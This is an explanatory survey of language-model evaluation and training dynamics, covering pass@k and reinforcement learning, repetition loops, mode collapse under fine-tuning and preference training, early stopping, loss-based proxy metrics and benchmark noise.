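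Pass@k does not always predict performance after reinforcement learning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several fine-tuning methods on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The method with the best scores before reinforcement learning had the worst scores afterwards, which agrees with Kang and colleagues. However, pass@k with a large k did not always rank the methods correctly either. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports no significant correlation between accuracy before and after reinforcement learning at any number of attempts. Every form of SFT still beat no SFT, even training on eight corrupted examples that showed only the answer format.

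### Matching the measure to the use

If a model will give each user one answer, the evidence favours judging it by its answers to unseen prompts, using accuracy where a correct answer exists and human or model preference where it doesn't. Held-out loss should not be used to decide when to stop training such a model. If a system will make many attempts and check them, pass@k is the right measure, with k close to the number of attempts it will make.

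Pass@k with a large k has the best record so far for predicting how well a model will do after reinforcement learning, and held-out loss is useful for comparing models fine-tuned on the same data. Pass@64 requires generating at least 64 answers to every test problem, which takes a lot of compute when each answer runs to thousands of tokens, whereas held-out loss can be measured without generating any. Kang and colleagues therefore suggest first discarding models with both a low score and a high held-out loss, then measuring pass@k only for the rest.

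## Studies of generated text: repetition and mode collapse

Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote, but two common failures appear only in text the model generates. One comes from decoding, because the most probable text is often repetitive or even empty, including for models with very low loss. The other is mode collapse, which comes mostly from post-training.

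### The most probable text is often bad text

An obvious way to use a language model is to search for the text it gives the highest probability. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tried this with GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model with under a billion parameters. They gave it the openings of web documents and had it continue each for up to 200 tokens. One of their methods was beam search, which repeatedly extends a set of partial texts by one token and keeps a fixed number of the most probable results.

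A text counted as stuck in a loop if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. The table also gives GPT-2's perplexity on each kind of text.

| Source of the text | Stuck in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.36% | 13.1 |

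The looping text has by far the lowest perplexity. Each time a phrase repeats, the model gives a higher probability to another repeat, and this happened with nearly every phrase the researchers tried, even random ones. People don't write this way. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because speakers avoid stating the obvious, so human text keeps including informative and therefore somewhat improbable words.

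Nucleus sampling, which the same paper introduced, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. If the continuations of "So long and thanks for" have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 and the total is 0.9, the method drops the last one and rescales the others to 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. This removes the very improbable tokens that make text from plain sampling incoherent, but keeps some randomness in the choice of token.

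Training data also contribute to loops. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in a model's training text and repetition in its output.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable German translation under a translation model for each of 2,169 English sentences. There are too many possible translations to check them all, but adding a token always lowers a translation's probability, so the search could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than the most probable complete one found so far. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search scored 30.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, because it failed to find the most probable translation more than half the time. Always using the most probable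 translation scored 2.1.

An empty translation can be more probable than a good one because a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model gives each token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 0.6, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 27,000. An empty translation with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is more probable than that, although a user who samples from the model would almost never see it.

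Better training would not necessarily help. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) point out in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfect model of its training text can have a terrible most probable output. Suppose a paper could have any of 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, but one training example in a trillion is one of ten bad texts. Each bad text then has a probability of 1 in 10 trillion, far higher than that of any single good abstract. The more ways there are to answer well, the less noise is needed to make a bad text the most probable output. In Llama 7B, the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions, and most of the exceptions were factual questions with one answer. For two instruction-tuned versions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%.

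Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 texts that varied widely in their probability under the model. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern they call the likelihood trap. For example, a continuation with a log-probability of −74 was reasonable, while one at −14 just repeated the prompt. For a text of 30 tokens, the length used in their main experiments, −58 corresponds to a loss of 1.9 nats per token.

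Less than 0.5% of the text sampled from the model fell beyond the turning point. Below that point, more probable text was better on average. The trap is therefore mainly a reason not to search for the most probable text, and it gives little reason to avoid choosing models by held-out loss.

### Loops in current models

According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers have largely abandoned beam search for conversation and creative writing. Loops became rarer as models grew and instruction data improved, but reappeared in models that reason at length before answering.

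Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open reasoning models on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram, a long phrase, appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model that supplied its training answers looped in 4%. A model that had learned perfectly from its teacher would loop no more often than the teacher, so the researchers attribute the extra looping to errors in learning.

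They explain how minimising cross-entropy can itself produce a loop. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the student can't tell the correct step from four others that are equally common in the training data, it gets the lowest loss by giving each of the five 14% and the restatement 30%. Greedy decoding then picks the restatement, and may pick it again the next time. Raising the temperature mostly stopped the loops, but the small models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

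The strongest models of 2025 rarely looped in ordinary use. Duan, Pang and colleagues found no loops from Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro on AIME problems (*Circular Reasoning*, 2026). On 700 tasks designed to provoke loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes, the two models looped about 5% to 7% of the time, almost always by repeating digits. One small open model looped on 62% of these tasks.

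Developers can also apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. But correct text sometimes has to repeat tokens, and code does so constantly. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a mild penalty reduced loops in several cases. With a stronger penalty, a small model's code degraded until it hit the length limit in 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task.

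### Why low pre-training loss does not cause mode collapse

When a model has only been pre-trained on broad text, its training strongly favors varied answers. Suppose a question has three equally good answers, which appear in the training text 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. A model that matches these frequencies has an expected loss of 1.03 nats per answer. If it instead gives the first answer a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, its expected loss is 2.31 nats, because it gives almost no probability to the two answers that appear half the time.

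Cross-entropy only preserves variety in the data, though. SFT datasets often contain one answer per prompt, so the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer all the probability. *PRISM* (2026) describes this problem in reasoning and code, where training on one solution per problem misses many valid methods. Adding more solutions does not always solve it, since the model can still settle on one dominant method. A model can therefore have very low training loss on a narrow SFT dataset and still show mode collapse, even though a low loss on broad text rules this out.

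### How reward training sharpens the distribution

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rewards come from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the model before this stage. Training then maximises:

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. This KL divergence is an average over the trained model's answers, whereas the one in cross-entropy training is an average over the text the model learns from. Because of this difference, the trained model can lose much of its variety by dropping good answers and incur only a small penalty. If the reference gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the trained model gives only the first, its cross-entropy on the reference's answers is infinite, but the KL divergence in the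 penalty is only ln(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats.

To find the best model under this objective, take the derivative with respect to the probability of each answer y, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, and set it to zero:

ln model(y) = ln reference(y) + reward(y)/β + constant

Taking the exponential of both sides gives:

model(y) ∝ reference(y) × exp(reward(y)/β)

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this result and notes that any answer with nonzero probability under the reference keeps a nonzero probability. This rules out mode collapse in a strict mathematical sense, but a user will not notice the difference between a probability of zero and one of 1 in 10,000.

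If all three answers have the same reward, their relative probabilities stay as they were. Something must therefore make the rewards differ even though the answers are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that it is typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer familiar text. They model it by adding a term to the true quality of the answer:

reward(y) = quality(y) + α × ln reference(y)

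The reference model's probability serves as a measure of how familiar the answer is. Substituting this into the previous formula gives:

model(y) ∝ reference(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

Among equally good answers, the last factor cancels out, so training raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, the power is 3. Cubing reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05.

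| Power | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Loss on the original mix (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.0001 | 3.37 |

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for this bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model's probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another's.

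This is good evidence that α is positive, but it doesn't establish how large the power is in a real model, because the estimates use the log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Two equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so part of the preference for probable text might be a preference for better writing.

### Which stage of training removes variety

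Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback generalised better to unfamiliar inputs than models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, but wrote much less varied summaries. Later studies tracked models through each stage of training.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues generated continuations of poems with successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They scored diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between continuations of the same poem. They measured similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces from each text, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Diversity fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after training on human preferences.

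About 70% of the drop therefore came during SFT, before the model had trained on any preferences, so typicality bias in preference data can't explain that part. However, this measure also counts nonsense as diverse, and base models often go off topic, so some of the drop during SFT may have been an improvement.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found that the data used at each stage also matter. Two branches of the Olmo 3 family went through the same sequence of SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning on different data, and lost different amounts of diversity. The loss of diversity was in the weights and did not come from having the model write out its reasoning first.

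*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, calculated as the exponential of the average entropy per token. For a single choice with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the branching factor is 2.8, and applying the power of 3 from the table above lowers it to 1.9. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, reports that post-training narrows the choice most sharply near the beginning of an answer. This limits the effect of later choices, since a story that always starts with the same sentence has fewer ways to continue.

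The narrowing makes models worse at some tasks. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions. The base models were better at picking random numbers, playing games such as rock-paper-scissors, and producing original creative writing. The post-trained models favored the number 7 and became almost fully predictable in some game positions, which an opponent can exploit. Models with better scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse at these tasks.

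### Different models, similar answers

Mode collapse would matter less if each model collapsed to a different answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens, using 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They sampled 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models, 25 of which they discuss in detail. They then measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

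The average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this last comparison is too easy a test, because any two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but it is much smaller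 than it first appeared.

The two teams also disagree about the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*. When the 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers formed two visible clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and had a language model label each comparison. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and the rest were spread over dozens of other images. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 subjects they tried.

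These figures still describe very repetitive models, but nobody has measured how repetitive people would be. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, so a model that copied human writing perfectly might use it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most of them came from language models. Comparisons between base models and their later versions avoid this problem because the base model is the baseline, so they are better evidence that training reduces variety.

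### Entropy and pass@k in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code needs no human raters, because a program can check the answers. Typicality bias can't affect this reward, but the answers can still become less varied.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the objective of maximizing average reward. If two methods both solve a problem, moving probability from one to the other leaves the average reward unchanged, so the reward doesn't keep both in use. Random sampling then favors the more common method. A correct method with a probability of 0.02 has only a 15% chance of appearing in eight attempts. When it doesn't appear, training can't reward it, and it loses probability as the other methods gain.

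Cui and colleagues measured the narrowing in 2025 across several families of models. They found that accuracy R and the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, H, closely followed a simple formula during training, with constants a and b fitted for each model and task:

R = b − a × e^H

According to the formula, the model gains accuracy by losing entropy, and with it variety, until entropy reaches zero and accuracy stops at b − a. About three quarters of both the gain in accuracy and the fall in entropy came in the first twelfth of training. But the formula describes training without special measures to preserve entropy. When Cui and colleagues blocked or penalised updates on the small share of tokens that lowered entropy most, and trained normally on the rest, the models kept exploring and reached higher accuracy.

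Also in 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this kind of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models solved as many and often more. Researchers saw the same trade-off in some SFT experiments. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly made models better at finding solutions that the base models could already produce.

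However, pass@k can overstate a base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of finding the right one in 256 attempts. Wen and colleagues replied in 2025 with a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. By that measure, the trained models stayed ahead even with many attempts. Random guessing is a much weaker explanation for the coding results, because a wrong program rarely passes all its tests.

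The training may also have been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems, including logic puzzles. They kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, so that the model could keep moving away from its starting point. The trained model beat the base model at every number of attempts on many tasks, including some that the base model never solved. So the crossing curves hold for common training methods, but they don't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can teach.

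Newer methods change the reward or the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. If a correct answer's original reward is 1, it becomes 2 for an answer with a probability of 0.5 and 10 for one with a probability of 0.1. In theory, training then ends with probabilities proportional to the original rewards. *PRISM* lists other approaches from 2025, such as extra rewards for varied answers and penalties that, like cross-entropy, are large when the model drops an answer the reference model would give.

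### Remedies and their costs

Increasing β reduces the sharpening but also limits how much the model can improve. In the earlier example with α = 2, doubling β from 1 to 2 lowers the power from 3 to 2, but it also weakens the effect of real differences in quality. If one answer's quality is 2 points higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by e², or about 7.4, when β is 1, but only by e, or about 2.7, when β is 2.

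Raising the temperature can't always undo the sharpening exactly. Sampling whole answers at a temperature of 3 would turn 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05 back into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But decoding applies the temperature to one token at a time, and Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues prove that this can't always give the same result. Suppose an answer starts with A or B, each with a probability of 0.5. A leads to two answers with overall probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and B to two answers at 0.25 each. At a temperature of 0.5 applied to whole answers, 58% would start with A, but the same temperature applied to each token would leave the split between A and B even. A high temperature also makes incoherent text more common.

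Verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, changes only the prompt, which takes less effort than retraining. The user asks the model for several answers together with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee. A model that always tells the most typical joke when asked for one will then produce the most typical list, which still contains five different jokes. In the experiment with Tulu 3, verbalized sampling kept diversity at about 30% after preference training, compared with 10.8% for ordinary prompting.

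People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The middle column of the table gives the results of asking for a list without probabilities.

| | One at a time | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) similarly finds that asking for probabilities works about as well as asking for all the answers at once, and sometimes worse. In one test, GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions with many correct answers. It covered 92.8% of the correct answers with a plain request and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. The basic version of verbalized sampling also lowered writing quality somewhat, though less in larger models, and quality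 dropped if the list was too long.

Rewording the request can help too. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever most language models would write. Among answers that the labeling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of answers it couldn't classify roughly doubled, so some of the new variety may just be obscure writing. They did not test whether the answers were better.

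### When less variety is what people want

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues express the trade-off between quality and variety as a single goal:

average quality + λ × entropy

The weight λ depends on the task. For translation it should be close to zero, because a reader wants one accurate version. It should be higher for open conversation, because a chatbot that always replies "I don't know" is useless, even though that reply is often reasonable.

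Sharpening can also correct errors. In the earlier example of a question that 70% of texts get right and 30% get wrong in the same way, raising the probabilities to the power of 3 makes the model right 93% of the time. If only 30% of the texts are right, the same power reduces the model's accuracy to 7%. Sharpening therefore helps a developer who wants reliable answers to questions that most writers get right, even though it reduces variety and raises the loss on ordinary text.

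Variety is more clearly valuable when someone uses many answers together. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics problems each and fine-tuned three smaller models on them. Before fine-tuning, the smaller models averaged 32.8% accuracy on three tests. They averaged 30.6% after training on problems requested one at a time, and 37.5% after training on problems from a multi-turn version of verbalized sampling. Simulations of people also need variety. If every simulated donor gives the same amount to a charity, the simulation can't show how donations vary, however plausible each conversation is.

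Much everyday use falls between these cases. Jiang and colleagues classified some 26,000 of about 37,000 short English requests to GPT-4 as open-ended and 9,000 as having a single answer. Many people who make an open-ended request probably want one good response and will never see what anyone else received, so a river metaphor may be adequate for them. The repetition becomes a problem when they ask again for something different, or when thousands of people publish the same metaphor.

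## How practitioners choose metrics, checkpoints and stopping points

The traditional rule for ending a training run is early stopping. A developer keeps some data out of training, chooses a measure to calculate on it, and then repeats these steps:

1. After a fixed amount of training, the evaluation interval, measure the model on the held-out data.
2. If the result is the best so far, save the weights and set a counter to zero.
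3. If it isn't, add one to the counter.
4. When the counter reaches a limit chosen in advance, the patience, stop and restore the saved weights.

Suppose a developer evaluates a model after every epoch, with a patience of 2. The numbers are invented.

| Epoch | Held-out loss | Evaluations without improvement | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 0 | 41% |
| 2 | 1.95 | 0 | 47% |
| 3 | 1.91 | 0 | 50% |
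| 4 | 1.93 | 1 | 52% |
| 5 | 1.97 | 2 | 53% |

Training stops after epoch 5, and the developer goes back to the epoch 3 weights, which score 50% on the task. If the same rule used the task score instead, the counter would still be at zero after epoch 5, so training would continue, and the best checkpoint so far would score 53%.

Developers use patience because loss measurements fluctuate. If the loss at epoch 4 had been slightly high by chance and had fallen to 1.88 at epoch 5, a patience of 1 would have ended the run too soon. The held-out data also can't give a fair final score, because the developer has picked the checkpoint that happened to do best on them. A fair score requires a third set of data that wasn't used to choose the checkpoint.

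### Why large pre-training runs rarely stop early

When most of the text is new to the model, held-out loss keeps falling and early stopping never triggers. Developers therefore usually decide the length of a large run before it starts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI did this for its open models. The 7-billion-parameter model made one pass over a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, or about 850 tokens per parameter. The 32-billion-parameter model stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 170 per parameter. Training the larger model, from pre-training through to the finished reasoning model, took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs. Pre-training and the other stages of base training took 47 of those days. At $2 per GPU-hour, the full 56 days would cost $2.75 million.

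Practitioners also consider how much computation the finished model will use. Training takes roughly 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and generating a token takes roughly 2 per parameter. A 70-billion-parameter model trained at the Chinchilla ratio, on 1.4 trillion tokens, needs about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The same amount of computation would train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 12 trillion tokens. The smaller model would have a somewhat higher loss, but would need only about a ninth of the computation to generate each token. For a model with many users, that saving can easily outweigh the higher loss. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), the strongest models go up to 100 times past the Chinchilla ratio to save computation, both in everyday use and when generating answers for reinforcement learning.

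The learning-rate schedule is another reason not to wait for the loss to flatten. Loss usually drops when developers lower the learning rate near the end, so a loss that looks flat in the middle of a run may still fall considerably. Developers need to know when the run will end to lower the rate on time. Ettinger and colleagues planned the 7-billion-parameter run for 5 trillion tokens, then stretched the second half of the schedule to use all their data.

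### What loss curves still show

Developers still watch the training loss closely because it is one of the quickest ways to notice that something has broken. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens should have a loss of ln 100,000, or about 11.5 nats. A much higher starting loss suggests a mistake in setting the initial weights. If the loss falls almost to zero within the first few thousand steps on fresh text, the model probably has access to the token it is supposed to predict.

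Sudden jumps in the loss are a sign that training is unstable. Google's developers saw about 20 of them while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022. Each time, they restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches, which solved the problem. When they trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, the loss didn't jump, so bad data alone couldn't have been the cause. No benchmark would have caught the jumps as quickly, since developers run benchmarks only occasionally.

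Loss is also good for comparing settings such as learning rates or batch sizes in short runs, because everything that usually confuses comparisons of loss, such as the tokenizer and the training text, is the same in each run. A learning rate that is far too high makes the loss diverge, and one that is far too low makes it fall slowly.

### When the training data differ

Patel and Han could not use loss to measure how much of the progress in pre-training between 2019 and 2025 came from better data and how much from better model designs and training methods. They took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year, and trained small models on different combinations of recipe and collection. A held-out set from any one collection would have favoured the models trained on that collection, so they compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. These scores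 were noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random seeds. At their largest training budget, better model designs and training methods had made training 3.7 times as efficient and better data had made it 12 times as efficient, though comparing models by loss could have hidden much of the gain from data.

One response is to measure loss separately on many kinds of text. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) provides a test set covering 546 domains, including academic fields, programming languages and individual Reddit forums. It also sets rules for fair comparisons, such as removing test passages from the training data and comparing unfinished models only at the same fraction of their planned training. The paper compares six one-billion-parameter models trained on different public datasets. Those trained only on general web pages did not improve consistently in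 some domains as training went on, which an average across domains can hide.

One model had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that overlapped with it in subject. The second score is worse than the model would get by guessing evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The cause was probably how the second collection had been processed, since the papers were similar. Magnusson and colleagues warn against assuming that a model with a lower loss on a domain has more of the skills that people in that domain value. They also found that a small number of very common tokens account for most of the loss.

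Practitioners still routinely track loss by domain. *OLMoE* (2024) shows separate loss curves for books, Reddit and code next to benchmark scores throughout pre-training. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compares models with different tokenizers on the small held-out set used for Olmo 3. According to the paper, this set has 18,523 documents from sources such as web pages, books, scientific papers and code.

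### Loss on the right answer

A more direct approach is to calculate loss only on the correct answers to test questions. Suppose a small model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.001 as the answer to a question about Australia's capital, and a slightly better model gives it 0.01. If both still answer "Sydney", both have an accuracy of zero. But the loss on the correct answer falls from 1.25 to 0.83 bits per byte, which shows that the second model is closer to getting it right.

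When developing Llama 3 in 2024, Meta's researchers predicted the loss on correct answers from the amount of training computation, then predicted accuracy from that loss. Their forecast for the largest model on a set of school science questions was only slightly too low, although the small training runs it relied on used thousands of times less computation.

Ettinger and colleagues used bits per byte on correct answers to choose the training mix for Olmo 3. They trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens drawn from the available sources in different proportions. For each task, they fitted a formula that predicts bits per byte from those proportions. They then searched for the mix with the lowest predicted average bits per byte across tasks, within limits on how often any source could repeat.

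The team checked the resulting mix of web topics by training models with a billion parameters. Compared with the natural mix, bits per byte fell by 0.056 on average. It rose on 13 of 54 tasks, but never by more than 0.035. So the small models were a useful guide to the larger ones, at least on this measure. For the largest models and the later stages of base training, the team switched to ordinary task scores, since those models were good enough for the scores to be informative.

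Loss on answers still needs a reference answer, so differences in wording can distort it, as they do in fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues also included a "masked perplexity" test, which counts only the tokens that are hard to learn in conversations between people and chatbots. This keeps easy tokens from dominating the average, but the result still depends on how the conversation is worded.

### Reading predictions along an expert's solution

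Hard problems need long solutions, and most tokens in a long solution don't decide whether it is correct. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, keep the reference solution but replace the plain average of the loss over its tokens. They run the model being evaluated over a solution written by a human expert or a stronger model, and record how well it predicts each token. The model being evaluated doesn't have to solve the problem or generate any text.

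They calculate ten statistics at each token. These include the loss, the rank the model gives to the expert's token, whether that token is among the model's top five, and the entropy of the model's predictions. There are also eight ways of weighting the tokens, for example by how rare they are or how uncertain the model is. Each combination gives one proxy metric, 80 in total:

proxy = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

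Here m is the statistic at a token and w is the token's weight. Suppose a model ranks the expert's token first at three of four positions, so its plain accuracy is 0.75. Two of those three tokens are common words with weights of 0.1, and the third is a rare word with a weight of 0.8. The token it missed is also rare, with a weight of 0.9. The weighted accuracy is then (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8) / 1.9, or about 0.53. Missing a rare word or number lowers the weighted accuracy much more than missing "the" would.

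Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming. They trained a simple ranking method on the proxies and scores from four tests, then applied it to two others. Its rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. The comparison favours the proxies somewhat, because the ranking method was trained on other test scores and the plain loss was not. The best single proxy, chosen in the same way, reached 0.54. The models had also gone through different kinds of post-training, which is when loss on web text is least informative.

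A second experiment tested ways to choose training data. Billion-parameter models trained on each of 25 text collections showed which collections were better, giving 300 pairs to compare. Decision accuracy is the share of these pairs that a method using less computation puts in the right order, so guessing would score about 0.5. The best proxy scored above 0.85 using models with only 4 million parameters, at about one hundred-thousandth of the computation needed for a billion-parameter model. Testing small models directly on the benchmarks took more than a tenth of that computation to do as well, roughly 10,000 times as much as the proxy. Very small models get benchmark questions right mostly by luck, but they already differ in how well they follow a worked solution.

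Patel and colleagues also used early Olmo 3 checkpoints to predict benchmark scores at the end of pre-training, about 18 times further into training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points when they predicted from a proxy and 5.9 when they predicted from loss on web text, but loss gave the better forecast on three of the ten benchmarks.

The main difficulty is knowing which proxy to use. Different ones worked best for comparing finished models, choosing data and forecasting. The 0.85 figure is for the best of the 80, so a developer who had to choose a proxy in advance might do worse. The experiments on data selection covered only multiple-choice tests, and none covered open-ended writing or long tasks with tools. *HE-SNR* (2026) takes a related approach to choosing models for software engineering partway through training. It measures entropy only among a model's most probable tokens,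 so thousands of very unlikely ones don't affect the result.

### How noisy are task scores?

Task tests measure something closer to what people want than training loss does, but their scores can vary a lot for reasons unrelated to ability. Ettinger and colleagues ran their reasoning tests three times on each of 14 models. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same model was 1.48 points on GPQA and 0.22 on MMLU. Suppose one checkpoint is truly 1 point better than another. If scores follow a normal distribution and the developer tests each checkpoint once, the better one will score higher about 68% of the time on GPQA but almost always on MMLU. Repeating the tests helps but takes more computation, and evaluation already used 10% to 20% of the computation while the team was developing its post-training methods.

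In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) use the ratio of signal to noise to judge whether a benchmark is reliable enough for such decisions. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores.

Suppose models score between 40 and 50 on one benchmark, with an average of 45, and a single model's score typically moves by 0.5 points between checkpoints. Dividing the range and the movement by the average gives a signal of 0.22 and noise of 0.011, a ratio of 20. On another benchmark, models score between 30 and 50, with an average of 40, but a single model's score typically moves by 4 points. The signal is 0.5 and the noise is 0.1, a ratio of only 5. A developer should trust the first benchmark more, even though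 the second spreads the models further apart.

Across the benchmarks they tested, Heineman and colleagues found that the ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of the variation in how accurately small models predicted the ranking of larger ones. Signal or noise alone predicted little. On one science test, a billion-parameter model's accuracy varied by 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. The ratio often improved when they replaced accuracy with a perplexity-based measure, removed noisy parts of a test, or averaged results over several checkpoints.

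Ettinger and colleagues used the same method to design their tests for Olmo 3. They dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to switch between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no. They kept a test of predicting what code does because it measured something useful, but left it out of the average because it would have added too much noise.

### Merging checkpoints

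Some of the noise comes from the weights themselves. Each batch of training data pushes them in a slightly different direction, so a single checkpoint may be unusually good or bad at a task. Merging reduces this noise by averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints. If the random errors in four checkpoints were independent, averaging would halve the standard deviation of the error. Checkpoints from one run share some of their errors, so the gain is usually smaller.

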